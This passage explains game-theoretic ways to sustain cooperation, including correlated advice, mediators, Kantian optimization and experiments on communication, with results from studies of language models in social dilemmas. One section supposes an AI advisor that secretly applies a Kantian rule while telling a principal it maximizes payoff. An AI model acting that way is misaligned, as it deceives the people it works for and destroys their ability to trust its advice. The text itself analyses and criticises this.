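A random device can also supply the recommendations. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes Aumann's original 1974 example, in which a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether the letter is A, and the second only whether it is C. In a slightly larger version of chicken, each player defects if the answer is yes and restrains if it is no, which again gives them 5 each.

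The advice works partly because it is private. If a public coin toss decided who had to give way, each player would average 4.5. The advisor does better by sometimes recommending restraint to both, but a player who knew this had happened would defect and take 7 instead of 6. Suppose the advisor recommends mutual restraint with probability *x* and splits the rest evenly between the two outcomes in which only one player gives way. The obedience constraint for "restrain" is then 6*x* + (1 − *x*) ≥ 7*x*, so *x* can be at most 1/2. At that limit, each player averages 5.25.

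Players may also obey a shared advisor that makes them worse off. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) warns that badly designed advice can lead to worse results than the Nash equilibria. Suppose the advisor in chicken recommends mutual defection one time in five, and each of the two outcomes where only one player defects two times in five. A player who hears "restrain" knows the other will defect, so restraining is best. A player who hears "defect" knows the other will restrain with probability 2/3, which makes the two moves equally good. Neither player can gain by disobeying, but each averages only 3.6.

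Good advice can achieve a great deal in a large group, as the game that Mitsche and colleagues study shows. Each person in a crowd decides whether to go to a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when packed. With one choice of parameters, staying home costs each person 1. Going costs 2.1 if nobody else goes, nothing if 90 percent go, and 1 if everyone does. In the best Nash equilibrium, everyone bears a cost of 1.

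By their formulas, the best advisor sends a random 90 percent of people to the bar with probability 11/12 and tells everyone to stay home otherwise. The average cost falls to 0.175. The occasional empty night makes people obey, because someone told to stay home can't tell whether the bar is pleasantly full or empty.

### Why nobody obeys a recommendation to restrain

Suppose the two firms in the original prisoner's dilemma share an advisor that can use any pattern of recommendations. When one firm is told to restrain, let *q* be the probability, given that recommendation, that its rival will restrain. Obeying is worth 2*q*, while racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Racing is better by 1 whatever *q* is, so any pattern that ever recommends restraint violates the obedience constraint. In the only correlated equilibrium, the advisor always tells both firms to race.

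The same proof works whenever defecting is dominant, as it was for the five firms that automated, even if the players could gain more by taking turns defecting than by both showing restraint. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 6, and each player gets 2 if both show restraint. If a coin toss decided which player defected alone, each would average 3. But the player told to show restraint would get 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting.

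The proof doesn't cover the commons game, where no extraction level is dominant, but coordinated advice fails there too. Each player's best level is 30 minus half of what it expects the other to take. Let *M* be the highest level the advisor ever recommends to either player, and *m* the lowest.

1. A player who hears *M* expects the other to take at least *m*, so *M* ≤ 30 − *m*/2.
2. A player who hears *m* expects the other to take at most *M*, so *m* ≥ 30 − *M*/2.
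3. Subtracting the second from the first gives *M* − *m* ≤ (*M* − *m*)/2, which is possible only if *M* = *m*.

The advisor can therefore recommend only one level, 20, which is the Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray cite a proof of the same result for a game with the same mathematical form, in which any number of firms compete by choosing quantities.

This failure extends beyond explicit recommendations. Aumann proves that the players' choices form a correlated equilibrium whenever two conditions hold. The players must start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned, and it must be common knowledge that each maximizes its expected payoff given what it knows. It doesn't matter whether they learned it from one advisor, from several or from the newspaper. Players who know the payoffs of the commons game and meet these conditions will take 20 each, whatever else anyone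 tells them. (The players who held back to 15 earlier did so because each wrongly expected the other to take 30, which violates the first condition.)

In a stag hunt, by contrast, a shared advisor can recommend restraint to both players, because if one obeys, the other earns 4 by obeying and only 3 by disobeying. The players would also have no reason to disobey if the advisor told both to defect, so the outcome depends on which recommendation the advisor picks.

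### A mediator that makes the moves

Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a more powerful kind of third party, a mediator that plays for anyone who lets it choose their move. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz applies it to the prisoner's dilemma. If both players use the mediator, it restrains for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Either player can still choose to restrain or defect without the mediator.

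The table adds this option to the two firms' game.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm hands over** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Handing over earns the same as racing if the rival restrains or races, and 1 more if the rival also hands over. A loyal advisor can therefore recommend it without forecasting what the rival will do. If both firms take the advice, each gets 2.

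Both firms racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival is certain to race gets 1 whether it races or hands over. But if there is any chance that the rival will hand over, handing over is better.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) get the same payoffs without a central mediator. In their example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. The lawyers know each other's types. A flexible lawyer works like the matching instructions for agents described earlier, so a spouse who hires one is no worse off than with a tough lawyer if the other spouse hires a tough one.

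Kalai and colleagues also explain why such arrangements succeed where recommendations fail. Disobeying a recommendation doesn't change what the other player does, but refusing to hand over a move does, because the mediator then defects on behalf of the other player. This threat is essential because if the mediator chose restraint for anyone who used it, regardless of what the other player did, handing over a move would be the same as choosing restraint, and racing would be better.

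A mediator can also improve on the best advice in chicken. If it follows the same rule, two players who both let it choose their moves get 6 each, compared with at most 5.25 from private recommendations that treat them alike. If only one player stays out, the mediator defects for the other, and the player who stayed out gets at most 2. More generally, Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can sustain any combination of moves that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium.

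### Six language models and four mechanisms

*CoopEval*, the study by Tewolde and colleagues behind some of the earlier results on AI models, compares mediators with three other ways to support cooperation. The six models played the prisoner's dilemma, the small traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

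- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but can see how a new partner has behaved. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** each model proposes a mediator, and the models vote on the proposals. Each then decides whether to hand its move to the winner.
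- **Contracts:** the models propose and vote on payments between players that depend on their moves. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

A contract can make restraint dominant without any outside fine. In the two firms' game, suppose each firm that restrains collects 1.5 from the other. If its rival restrains, a firm then earns 2 by restraining and 1.5 by racing. If its rival races, it earns 1.5 by restraining and 1 by racing.

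The table scales the results so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, fuller version** | 0.23 | Not calculated |
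| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection favored models that exploited cooperative ones, and the little cooperation there was nearly disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated with each other earned the most and took over. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because players keep changing partners and the results don't reduce to a contest between fixed sets of models.

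In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although the proof for reputation uses the fuller version. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four, so the theory doesn't explain why some worked so much better than others. The exact ranking is uncertain, since the margins of error are 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation, but reputation was clearly weaker than contracts. Reputation is meant to reward cooperation, but models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

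On the same scale, mediation scored 0.83 in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 0.47 in the three-player public goods game, where contracts scored 0.88. Some of the proposed mediators were badly designed, and the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use good ones. GPT-4o sometimes identified handing its move to the mediator as the dominant choice, then picked at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

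Contracts move payoffs between players, so one side can end up with more than full cooperation would give it. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to Claude sometimes being too nice. A principal whose agent signs contracts on its behalf needs an advisor that can recognize a bad one.

The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest under every mechanism, even when they cooperated. We would expect the same of loyal advisors whose principals had a mediator or a contract available. But the experiment's software carried out the mediators' rules and the contracts' payments, so the models did not have to account for the risk that these would not be enforced.

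### Why the players must know and trust the rule

Outside a laboratory, trust is the main difficulty. Tennenholtz describes this kind of mediator as a reliable party that can't force anyone to use it, so players who doubt its reliability can stay out. Suppose a firm suspects that the mediator secretly serves its rival and, if both firms hand over their moves, might choose restraint for the firm and racing for the rival. If the firm thinks the mediator will keep to its rule with probability *t*, handing over its move when its rival does too is worth 2*t*. Racing instead is worth 1, so the firm's loyal advisor recommends handing over only if *t* is above one half.

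The players also have to know the rule. A firm that isn't sure the mediator will race on its behalf when the rival stays out risks a payoff of 0. If an advisor only recommends, the rule has to be public but each draw has to stay secret, as the example of chicken showed.

Some arrangements need less trust. Mitsche and colleagues mention an algorithm that lets a group of players simulate an advisor among themselves, even if a fraction of them try to sabotage it. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract that replaces a trusted coin toss. Each of two players seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, one player gets the disputed item, and if they don't, the other does. A player who picks at random makes the odds even, whatever the other picks. The players still need someone to enforce the result.

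Players may have reasons to withhold information that an advisor needs. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a navigation app that suggests routes based on traffic. Drivers can ignore its suggestions, lie to it or not use it. Even if the suggestions are good, a driver might gain by opting out, because the app would then send everyone else a different way. For large groups in which no one person matters much to any other, the paper solves this by limiting how far one person's report can change the advice others receive, so that nobody can gain much by opting out. The solution wouldn't work for two rival firms, because each matters a great deal to the other.

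### Who writes the rule

Both firms may be willing to use a mediator that treats them unequally. Suppose it chooses restraint for both firms three quarters of the time, and otherwise chooses restraint for the first and racing for the second. If both firms let it choose their moves, the first averages 1.5 and the second 2.25. Both do better than the 1 they would get by racing, so if this were the only mediator available, both loyal advisors would recommend it. But the first firm's advisor would much prefer the equal rule, while the second firm's advisor would prefer this one.

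The firms therefore have to bargain over the mediator before they can use it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game, a rich enough set of conditional commitments can support every feasible division that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. They compare the resulting problem to a real estate office with many contracts, where a contract takes effect only if buyer and seller both sign it. Without talking, the two would probably pick different contracts. Cheap talk was useless in the prisoner's dilemma itself, but it helps here because both sides want to agree on something.

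The models in *CoopEval* solved the same problem by voting. Each could approve any number of proposals, and in most of the games at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. One good proposal was often enough, even if the other models proposed poor ones.

People outside the game have no vote, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion, such as two firms using a mediator to keep prices high.

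### Can one advisor be loyal to both sides?

In chicken, a shared advisor has to keep each player from learning what it recommended to the other, because when it recommends restraint to both, a player who knew this would gain by defecting. If the advisor secretly tells the first player what it recommended to the second, the first player's average payoff rises from 5 to 5.33 and the second's falls to 3.67. If it secretly tells both, and each believes that only they were told, both defect whenever it has recommended restraint to both, and each averages 3.

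The advisor can keep the secret and still be honest, because the players know the rule. A player who hears "restrain" correctly believes there is an even chance the other heard the same. Whether keeping the secret is disloyal depends on when one asks, as it did with Gauthier's conditional cooperators. Before the draw, each player gains from an advisor that will keep the secret, since each would otherwise expect a payoff of 4.67. After the draw, an advisor loyal to only one player would reveal it.

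In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared advisor that can only make recommendations cannot reconcile its loyalties to the two firms. Following any recommendation to restrain lowers a firm's payoff by 1, so an advisor that serves each firm separately tells both to race.

A mediator avoids this conflict because each firm individually benefits from handing over its decision. But the mediator may later have to act against its clients' interests. Suppose the five firms in the layoff model have a mediator that holds back automation if all five hand over their decisions, and otherwise automates for those that did. If four hand over and the fifth automates on its own, all five lose 0.4 under this rule. The four clients would prefer the mediator to hold back for them, since they would then lose only 0.2 each. If the fifth firm expects the mediator to relent, it will stay out and gain 0.4. If it expects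 the mediator to keep to the rule, it will hand over its decision and get 0 instead of −0.4.

It therefore seems better to keep the roles of advisor and mediator separate. Each firm can have its own advisor that serves only that firm, checks the mediator's rule and recommends using it. The mediator should follow the rule even when every client would like an exception.

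## Kantian optimization as a different rule for advice

A mediator gets two firms to show restraint by making their moves for them. The economist John Roemer thinks players can often cooperate without a mediator if they choose their strategies differently. A player looking for a best reply treats the other players' choices as fixed. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2019) proposes that each player instead ask, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?"

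Roemer calls this Kantian optimization, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A Kantian player still wants the highest payoff for itself and doesn't need to care about others, but it compares only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing.

In a simple Kantian equilibrium, all players take the same action, and none of them would prefer that they all took a different one. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each firm compares a payoff of 2 for mutual restraint with 1 for mutual racing, so both restrain. In the commons game, each player prefers that both take 15, half the joint optimum, so each earns 450 instead of the 400 from the ordinary equilibrium.

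Players don't need to forecast each other's moves to apply this rule. With the payoffs used earlier for AI races, Kantian players also choose restraint in the stag hunt, where mutual restraint gives each player 4 and mutual racing gives 2, and in chicken, where the payoffs are 6 and 0.

Kantian optimizers don't always restrain completely. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 6 and a lone restrainer 0, while mutual restraint gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1. If both players restrain with probability *p*, each averages 1 + 4*p* − 3*p*². This average is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 2.33, compared with 2 if both always restrain, because a lone defector gets so much. Roemer (2010) found that the rule leads to "considerable but not unqualified cooperation".

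### Following the rule alone

A player who follows the Kantian rule when others don't can lose a lot. In the commons game, a rival that replies to 15 with 22.5 earns 506.25 and leaves the Kantian player with 337.50. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone Kantian firm gets 0.

Roemer accepts that the Nash equilibrium is the rational solution to a game that really is played only once. He thinks people ask the Kantian question when they see that they are all in the same boat and have learned from experience to trust each other. Many are conditional Kantians, who will recycle or go on strike only if enough others do. (Gauthier's conditional cooperators similarly restrain only when they expect others to.)

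Conditional cooperation can be fragile. Suppose one of ten workers will strike whatever the others do, another will join after seeing one person on strike, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up on strike. But if someone who never strikes replaces the worker who needed to see only one striker, the strike never grows beyond one person. Honest information about what others are doing can therefore lead conditional Kantians either to cooperate or to defect.

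### A different preference or a mistake about causes?

Many economists would explain a Kantian player's restraint by saying that the payoffs omit something, such as a warm glow from doing the right thing. Roemer replies that the glow is a side effect. He enjoys seeing his daughter understand the quadratic formula, but that enjoyment isn't why he teaches it to her.

Roemer also argues that changing people's preferences doesn't always reproduce the Kantian rule. When the players are alike, the Kantian outcome is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player tries to maximize everyone's total payoff. He doubts that people who cooperate are trying to do that, though he offers this as a conjecture. When the players differ, he finds no simple change of preferences that works.

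Another objection is that the rule rests on a confusion about causes. A firm controls only its own move, and its restraint doesn't make its rival restrain, so it's unclear why it should matter that mutual restraint is better than mutual racing. Roemer appeals to trust, but trust isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that is certain its rival will restrain still does better by racing, which gets it 3. The firm also needs to believe that restraint is the right thing to do.

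In his *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), Roemer admits that he had been ambiguous about whether the rule is rational or moral. If it is moral, an advisor who recommends restraint is giving moral advice and shouldn't present it as a better calculation of the firm's interests.

### Unequal players

The rule is harder to apply when players differ. Suppose that in the commons game, the effort of extracting *e* lowers the first player's payoff by *e*²/2 and the second's by *e*². The first then wants everyone to take 12 and the second wants everyone to take 10, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium.

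Roemer's multiplicative form covers such cases. A player considering fishing 5 percent more asks whether they would like everyone to fish 5 percent more. In equilibrium, no player wants to scale everyone's effort by the same factor. Here, that happens when the first player takes 15 and the second takes 7.5. If both amounts were scaled by *r*, the players would earn 900*r* − 450*r*² and 450*r* − 225*r*², respectively, and both payoffs are highest at *r* = 1.

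| | First player takes | Second player takes | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary equilibrium** | 16.4 | 10.9 | 402 | 238 |
| **Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium** | 15 | 7.5 | 450 | 225 |

Roemer proves that such an outcome is Pareto efficient in a fishery where every player takes something and keeps its own catch. But the second player earns 13 less than in the ordinary equilibrium, so its loyal advisor would recommend rejecting the rule unless the first player offered compensation. A payment of 20 would leave both better off than in that equilibrium. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) argues that unequal players face three obstacles to stable Kantian cooperation even if they can commit to it, and that redistribution beforehand can remove one of these obstacles.

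Without effort costs, the multiplicative rule allows too many outcomes. If the players take *E* in total, each would like to scale everyone's extraction by 30/*E*, so any two positive amounts that add up to 30 are an equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, the first player takes 10 and earns only 300, while the second takes 20.

The outcome can depend on where the players start, and *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) makes the same point about Roemer's equilibrium in a fishing game. If both players start at 20, both want to cut back by a quarter, to 15. If one has already hired the aggressive agent described earlier, they start at 28 and 16 and scale back to about 19 and 11, which earns them 573 and 327. A player that expects the others to adopt the rule therefore has a reason to take more beforehand.

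*Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) shows that the result also depends on how the players measure their actions. Suppose each player can fish for up to 30 days, and they scale the days they stay ashore instead of the days they fish. Then, in the only equilibrium in which they catch anything, each player fishes for 15 days.

The philosopher Natalie Gold raises a similar problem in a review of Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, using an example from David Lewis. Two people are cut off during a phone call. If both call back, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. They can reconnect if both follow the rule "call back only if you made the original call". People therefore have to agree on what counts as doing the same thing before they can all do it.

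Gold also points out that the right scaling depends on how people share what they produce. The multiplicative form is efficient if all fishers keep their own catch. If hunters split their catch equally, each should instead ask whether they would like everyone to take a two-hour nap. Roemer suggests that societies that found the efficient rule may have done better, but he mainly presents the more complicated forms as recommendations for groups that want to cooperate. Gold finds this a little disingenuous, since Roemer also uses the theory to explain how people behave.

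The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found small fishing communities that limit fishing times and reach efficient outcomes in which all fishers keep their own catch. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* notes that any such outcome is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, but adds that we don't know whether the fishers reason this way.

### Homo moralis: a partly Kantian player

A player can also follow the Kantian rule only in part. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who puts some weight, *k*, on the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, and the rest on its actual payoff. If *u*(*e*, *t*) is its payoff from playing *e* against *t*, it maximizes

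(1 − *k*) × *u*(*e*, *t*) + *k* × *u*(*e*, *e*).

In the basic game, if the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 3(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 3 − 2*k*. If the rival races, restraint is worth 2*k* and racing is worth 1. Either way, restraint is at least as good as racing once *k* reaches 1/2. In the commons game, two players with weight *k* each take 60/(3 + *k*). When *k* is 1/2, each takes about 17 and earns 441, which is most of the gain from full cooperation.

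The threshold of 1/2 is the same as for a firm that cares about its rival's payoff, but the two motives can lead to different choices. In the stag hunt against a rival that is certain to race, restraint gives the firm 0 and the rival 3, while racing gives each of them 2. Even a firm that valued its rival's payoff as much as its own would race. A homo moralis with *k* above 1/2 would restrain, because it gives enough weight to the 4 that each would get if both restrained.

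Alger and Weibull ask which preferences would survive if those that led to higher payoffs became more common. People in their model can't see each other's preferences, but they may meet their own type more often than by chance, perhaps because they mostly deal with relatives, neighbors or members of the same religion. The variable *s* measures this tendency, from 0 if meetings are random to 1 if people meet only their own type. Alger and Weibull find that the stable weight *k* equals *s*.

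In the basic game, a rare racer in a population that restrains meets another racer with probability *s* and otherwise meets a restrainer, so it averages 3 − 2*s*. The others average about 2, so racers die out if *s* is above 1/2. A homo moralis makes the same calculation with *k* in place of *s*. Selfishness wins if meetings are random, because *s* is then zero.

Later work qualifies these evolutionary arguments. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's (2013) result and a way to repair it, and shows that the result fails if players can randomize or coordinate on different moves. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, disputes Roemer's claim that Kantian players drive out selfish ones in games of pure coordination. Even if the evolutionary result holds, it doesn't give a firm facing a particular rival any reason to become a homo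 moralis.

### Language models trained to be Kantian

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be a homo moralis with *k* = 1/2. Each version learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The table shows how often each version cooperated across six sets of payoffs, along with results for people from an earlier experiment.

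| | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o without this training** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **Self-interested version** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Homo moralis version** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

GPT-4o already cooperated almost all the time, so the homo moralis training didn't make it more cooperative overall, but the training does seem to have made it more sensitive to payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation paid each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator got 10. After the other player cooperated, the original model cooperated 90 percent of the time and the homo moralis version only 32 percent. This fits Kantian reasoning because each player was equally likely to move first or second. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50, more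 than the 45 from mutual cooperation.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the weight *k* that best fit each model's choices. It was 0.05 for the original model and 0.41 for the homo moralis version, compared with 0.10 for people. These estimates are rough, since the self-interested version's was 0.17 even though its training examples used a weight of zero. Describing the desired values in a prompt worked less well than training. With either description, GPT-4o still cooperated a lot and didn't adjust consistently to the payoffs.

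The researchers then had pairs of models set prices for two competing firms. The equilibrium price for a single round was 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.93. When the instructions encouraged high prices, all the pairs charged more than 1.47, but the homo moralis pair charged the least. When the instructions encouraged competition, the homo moralis pair often charged slightly less than 1.47.

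The low prices aren't what we would expect from Kantian firms. Each firm would want both to charge 1.93, so a homo moralis should charge more than a selfish firm does. Perhaps the model learned a looser idea of fairness instead of the rule itself. The pattern may also be unreliable, since there were only three runs of 300 rounds for each pair and set of instructions.

### Is a Kantian advisor loyal?

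Lu and colleagues also asked the models to rate, out of 100, their willingness to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The self-interested version gave a rating of 20 if it was riding with a family member and 87.5 if it was riding with a coworker. The homo moralis version gave about 66 in both cases. A parent who asked it for advice might not want family members and coworkers treated alike.

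Some principals want to act as they would have everyone act. An advisor that applies the Kantian rule for them is loyal, as is one that helps a founder keep a promise when the founder would rather lose money than break it. If the principal is a conditional Kantian, the advisor also has to be honest about how likely the others are to cooperate.

An advisor that silently applies the Kantian rule for a principal who only wants the highest payoff is neither loyal nor honest. If a firm asks which move will earn it the most and the advisor says to restrain, the firm will conclude that restraint earns the most, when it earns 1 less whatever the rival does. In the commons game, the loss depends on how much the other player takes. Taking 15 lowers the principal's payoff by 56 if the other player also takes 15, and by 14 if the other player takes 22.5.

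This deception could still make everyone better off. If one company supplied both firms' advisors and secretly built the rule into them, each firm would get 2 instead of 1. But either firm could then get 3 by switching to a loyal advisor, and a firm that discovered the deception would have reason to doubt everything else its advisor had told it.

The advisor could instead offer the rule openly. It could tell the firm that racing earns more whatever the rival does, that both firms would do better if both held back, and that the firm may want to do its part for that reason. This advice is honest, and it is loyal as long as the advisor leaves the choice to the firm. A firm that cares only about its own payoff will still race.

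Offering the rule openly is more useful when the players can sign a binding agreement. Roemer suggests recommending the multiplicative equilibrium to a fishing community, although calculating it would require knowing the fishers' preferences. In the original commons game, a loyal advisor could recommend a contract holding both players to 15, even if the principal has no interest in Kantian ethics.

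## What experiments on advice and communication show

An advisor that openly offers the Kantian rule can change a firm's choice only if the firm cares about more than its own payoff. Experiments suggest that many people do, especially after they have talked to each other.

People who can talk before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperate much more often, although in theory cheap talk shouldn't matter, for the reasons given earlier. *I Cannot Cheat On You After We Talk* cites David Sally's 1995 analysis of 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments, which found a significant increase in cooperation. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) puts the average increase from meeting and talking at 40 percentage points, citing Sally and the psychologist Daniel Balliet.

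Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, which is a large effect for psychology. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by 0.46. Talking helped more in larger groups.

### Agreements in a laboratory commons

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim by letting players talk, fine each other, or do both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reviews the results of such experiments.

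Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round and divided them between a shared resource and an alternative with a fixed return. The game has the same form as the earlier fishing game, with 72 in place of 60. In equilibrium, each player puts 8 tokens into the resource, for a total of 64, but the group would earn the most with a total of 36. The table shows how much groups with 25 tokens per player gained from the resource, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The equilibrium gain is 39 percent.

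| | Gain | Gain after subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| **No talk, no fines** | 21% | 21% |
| **Fines only** | 37% | 9% |
| **One conversation** | 55% | 55% |
| **A conversation before every round** | 73% | 73% |
| **One conversation, fines imposed by the researchers** | 85% | 67% |
| **A conversation, then fines that the players voted for** | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone did more harm than good because players paid to fine each other too often. They worked much better once players had agreed on what counted as cheating. The figures for fines adopted by vote cover only the groups that adopted them, which may have been more cooperative to begin with.

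Players kept most of their agreements even without fines, breaking them 25 percent of the time after a single conversation and 13 percent when they could talk before every round. The temptation to cheat still mattered. If all eight players agreed to share the best total equally, cheating could raise a player's own gain about 2.5-fold with 25 tokens, but only about 1.9-fold with 10. When players had 10 tokens and could talk repeatedly, groups achieved 99 percent of the possible gain.

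Loyal advisors could have helped the groups that neither talked nor issued fines, because those groups overused the resource even more than self-interested players would be expected to. If every player had received an accurate forecast and chosen the best reply, the group's gain would have risen from 21 to 39 percent, still less than groups gained after a single conversation.

Players got more from the conversations than knowledge of which plan was best for the group. In an experiment by Robert Moir that Ostrom describes, the researcher only announced the best joint plan. Players changed their behavior in the next round and then went back to overusing the resource. R. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott had also found that announcing the best plan did not increase cooperation in a public goods game. Ostrom thinks players also need to agree on a plan, see others keep to it, and have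 a chance to scold those who don't.

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) found that communication raised contributions to a public good more than punishment did. Only communication significantly raised players' earnings once the cost of punishment was included.

### Promises, group identity and judging character

Talking might help people cooperate because they don't like to break promises, because they come to see each other as part of a group, or because they learn whom they can trust. In an experiment, He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Their payoffs were four times those of the two firms. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector got 12 and a lone cooperator got nothing.

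Some pairs met only after choosing, and others met in silence for ten seconds before choosing. A third group talked for two minutes but couldn't make promises or say anything else that either choice would turn into a lie. A fourth group talked freely for two minutes. The payoffs in the table follow from how often the members of each pair made the same choice.

| | Players who cooperated | Average payoff of cooperators | Average payoff of defectors |
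|---|---|---|---|
| **Met after choosing** | 21% | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| **Met in silence** | 24% | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| **Talked without promises** | 43% | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| **Talked freely** | 77% | 7.0 | 7.3 |

Just seeing the other person made no significant difference to cooperation. Talking without making promises made a difference, and talking freely had a much larger effect. Of the 74 people who talked freely, 61 made some kind of promise, and 54 of those 61 cooperated. Only three of the 13 who made no promise cooperated.

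He and colleagues also asked players how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. They estimate that about three quarters of the effect of talking came from players judging their partners and responding to what they learned, and the rest from a reluctance to break promises. This estimate assumes that players' beliefs influenced their choices. Some may instead have decided to defect and then justified it by saying their partner was unlikely to cooperate.

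After talking freely, players were fairly good at predicting whether their partners would cooperate. On average, they rated the chance of cooperation 37 percentage points higher for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected. After a silent meeting, the difference was only 2 points.

The last row of the table therefore closely resembles Gauthier's argument for conditional cooperation. Defectors earned barely more than cooperators because they were more often paired with other defectors. But once the conversation was over, a player could still gain 4 by defecting, whatever the partner had decided. A loyal advisor to someone who cared only about money would have recommended talking, promising to cooperate and then defecting.

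Most players didn't do this, presumably because they cared about more than money. Suppose that cheating a cooperative partner feels as bad as losing 6. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 6 instead of 12, which is less than the 8 from mutual cooperation. The game becomes the earlier stag hunt with every payoff doubled, and an advisor who understands the player's feelings recommends cooperation if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. Before choosing, players put that chance at 38 percent on average if there was no meeting and 70 percent if they had talked freely.

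These results suggest that the first premise of the argument for defection is false for many people, because they care about more than the money on offer. The results therefore don't refute the theory of cheap talk. The premise might be true more often of companies, whose managers have duties to shareholders and may never meet the people they harm.

### When talking helps less

Group identity may matter more than the results of the silent meetings suggest. In *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024) had 216 villagers in northern Namibia play a public goods game. Some groups discussed an unrelated topic before they learned about the game, so they couldn't make promises about it. They cooperated more than groups that didn't talk, but less than groups that could discuss the game. Both kinds of conversation raised cooperation mainly among people who weren't already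 close.

Talking about the game improved players' understanding of it, but this didn't explain the rise in cooperation. Players also didn't come to expect more cooperation from each other, which is evidence against the idea that talking works mostly by building trust. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people may feel bound to keep a commitment whatever they expect others to do.

Statements of intent alone seem to do little to raise contributions. Hoenow and Pourviseh describe three studies in which players could tell each other only how much they intended to contribute. Contributions didn't rise in any of them, and in one they fell. This fits the threshold experiments described earlier, where players usually broke their pledges if keeping them was costly.

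*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no fixed end, so cooperation could be an equilibrium. Some forms of communication didn't increase cooperation, and it fell when players could publicly commit to their actions.

### Advice from earlier players

In the experiments described so far, players talked to the people they were about to play with. In *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006) instead had each group of players in a linear public goods game leave written advice for the next group.

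Advice reached players in three ways. Private advice went from one player to a single successor, while public advice went to everyone in the next group. In the third version, the experimenter also read the advice aloud, so that it was common knowledge.

When the advice was common knowledge, players contributed a lot and free-rode less. Most of the advice urged high contributions, and hearing it made players expect others to give more. A purely selfish player would still have kept their money, since contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. The advice worked because enough players wanted to contribute if others did.

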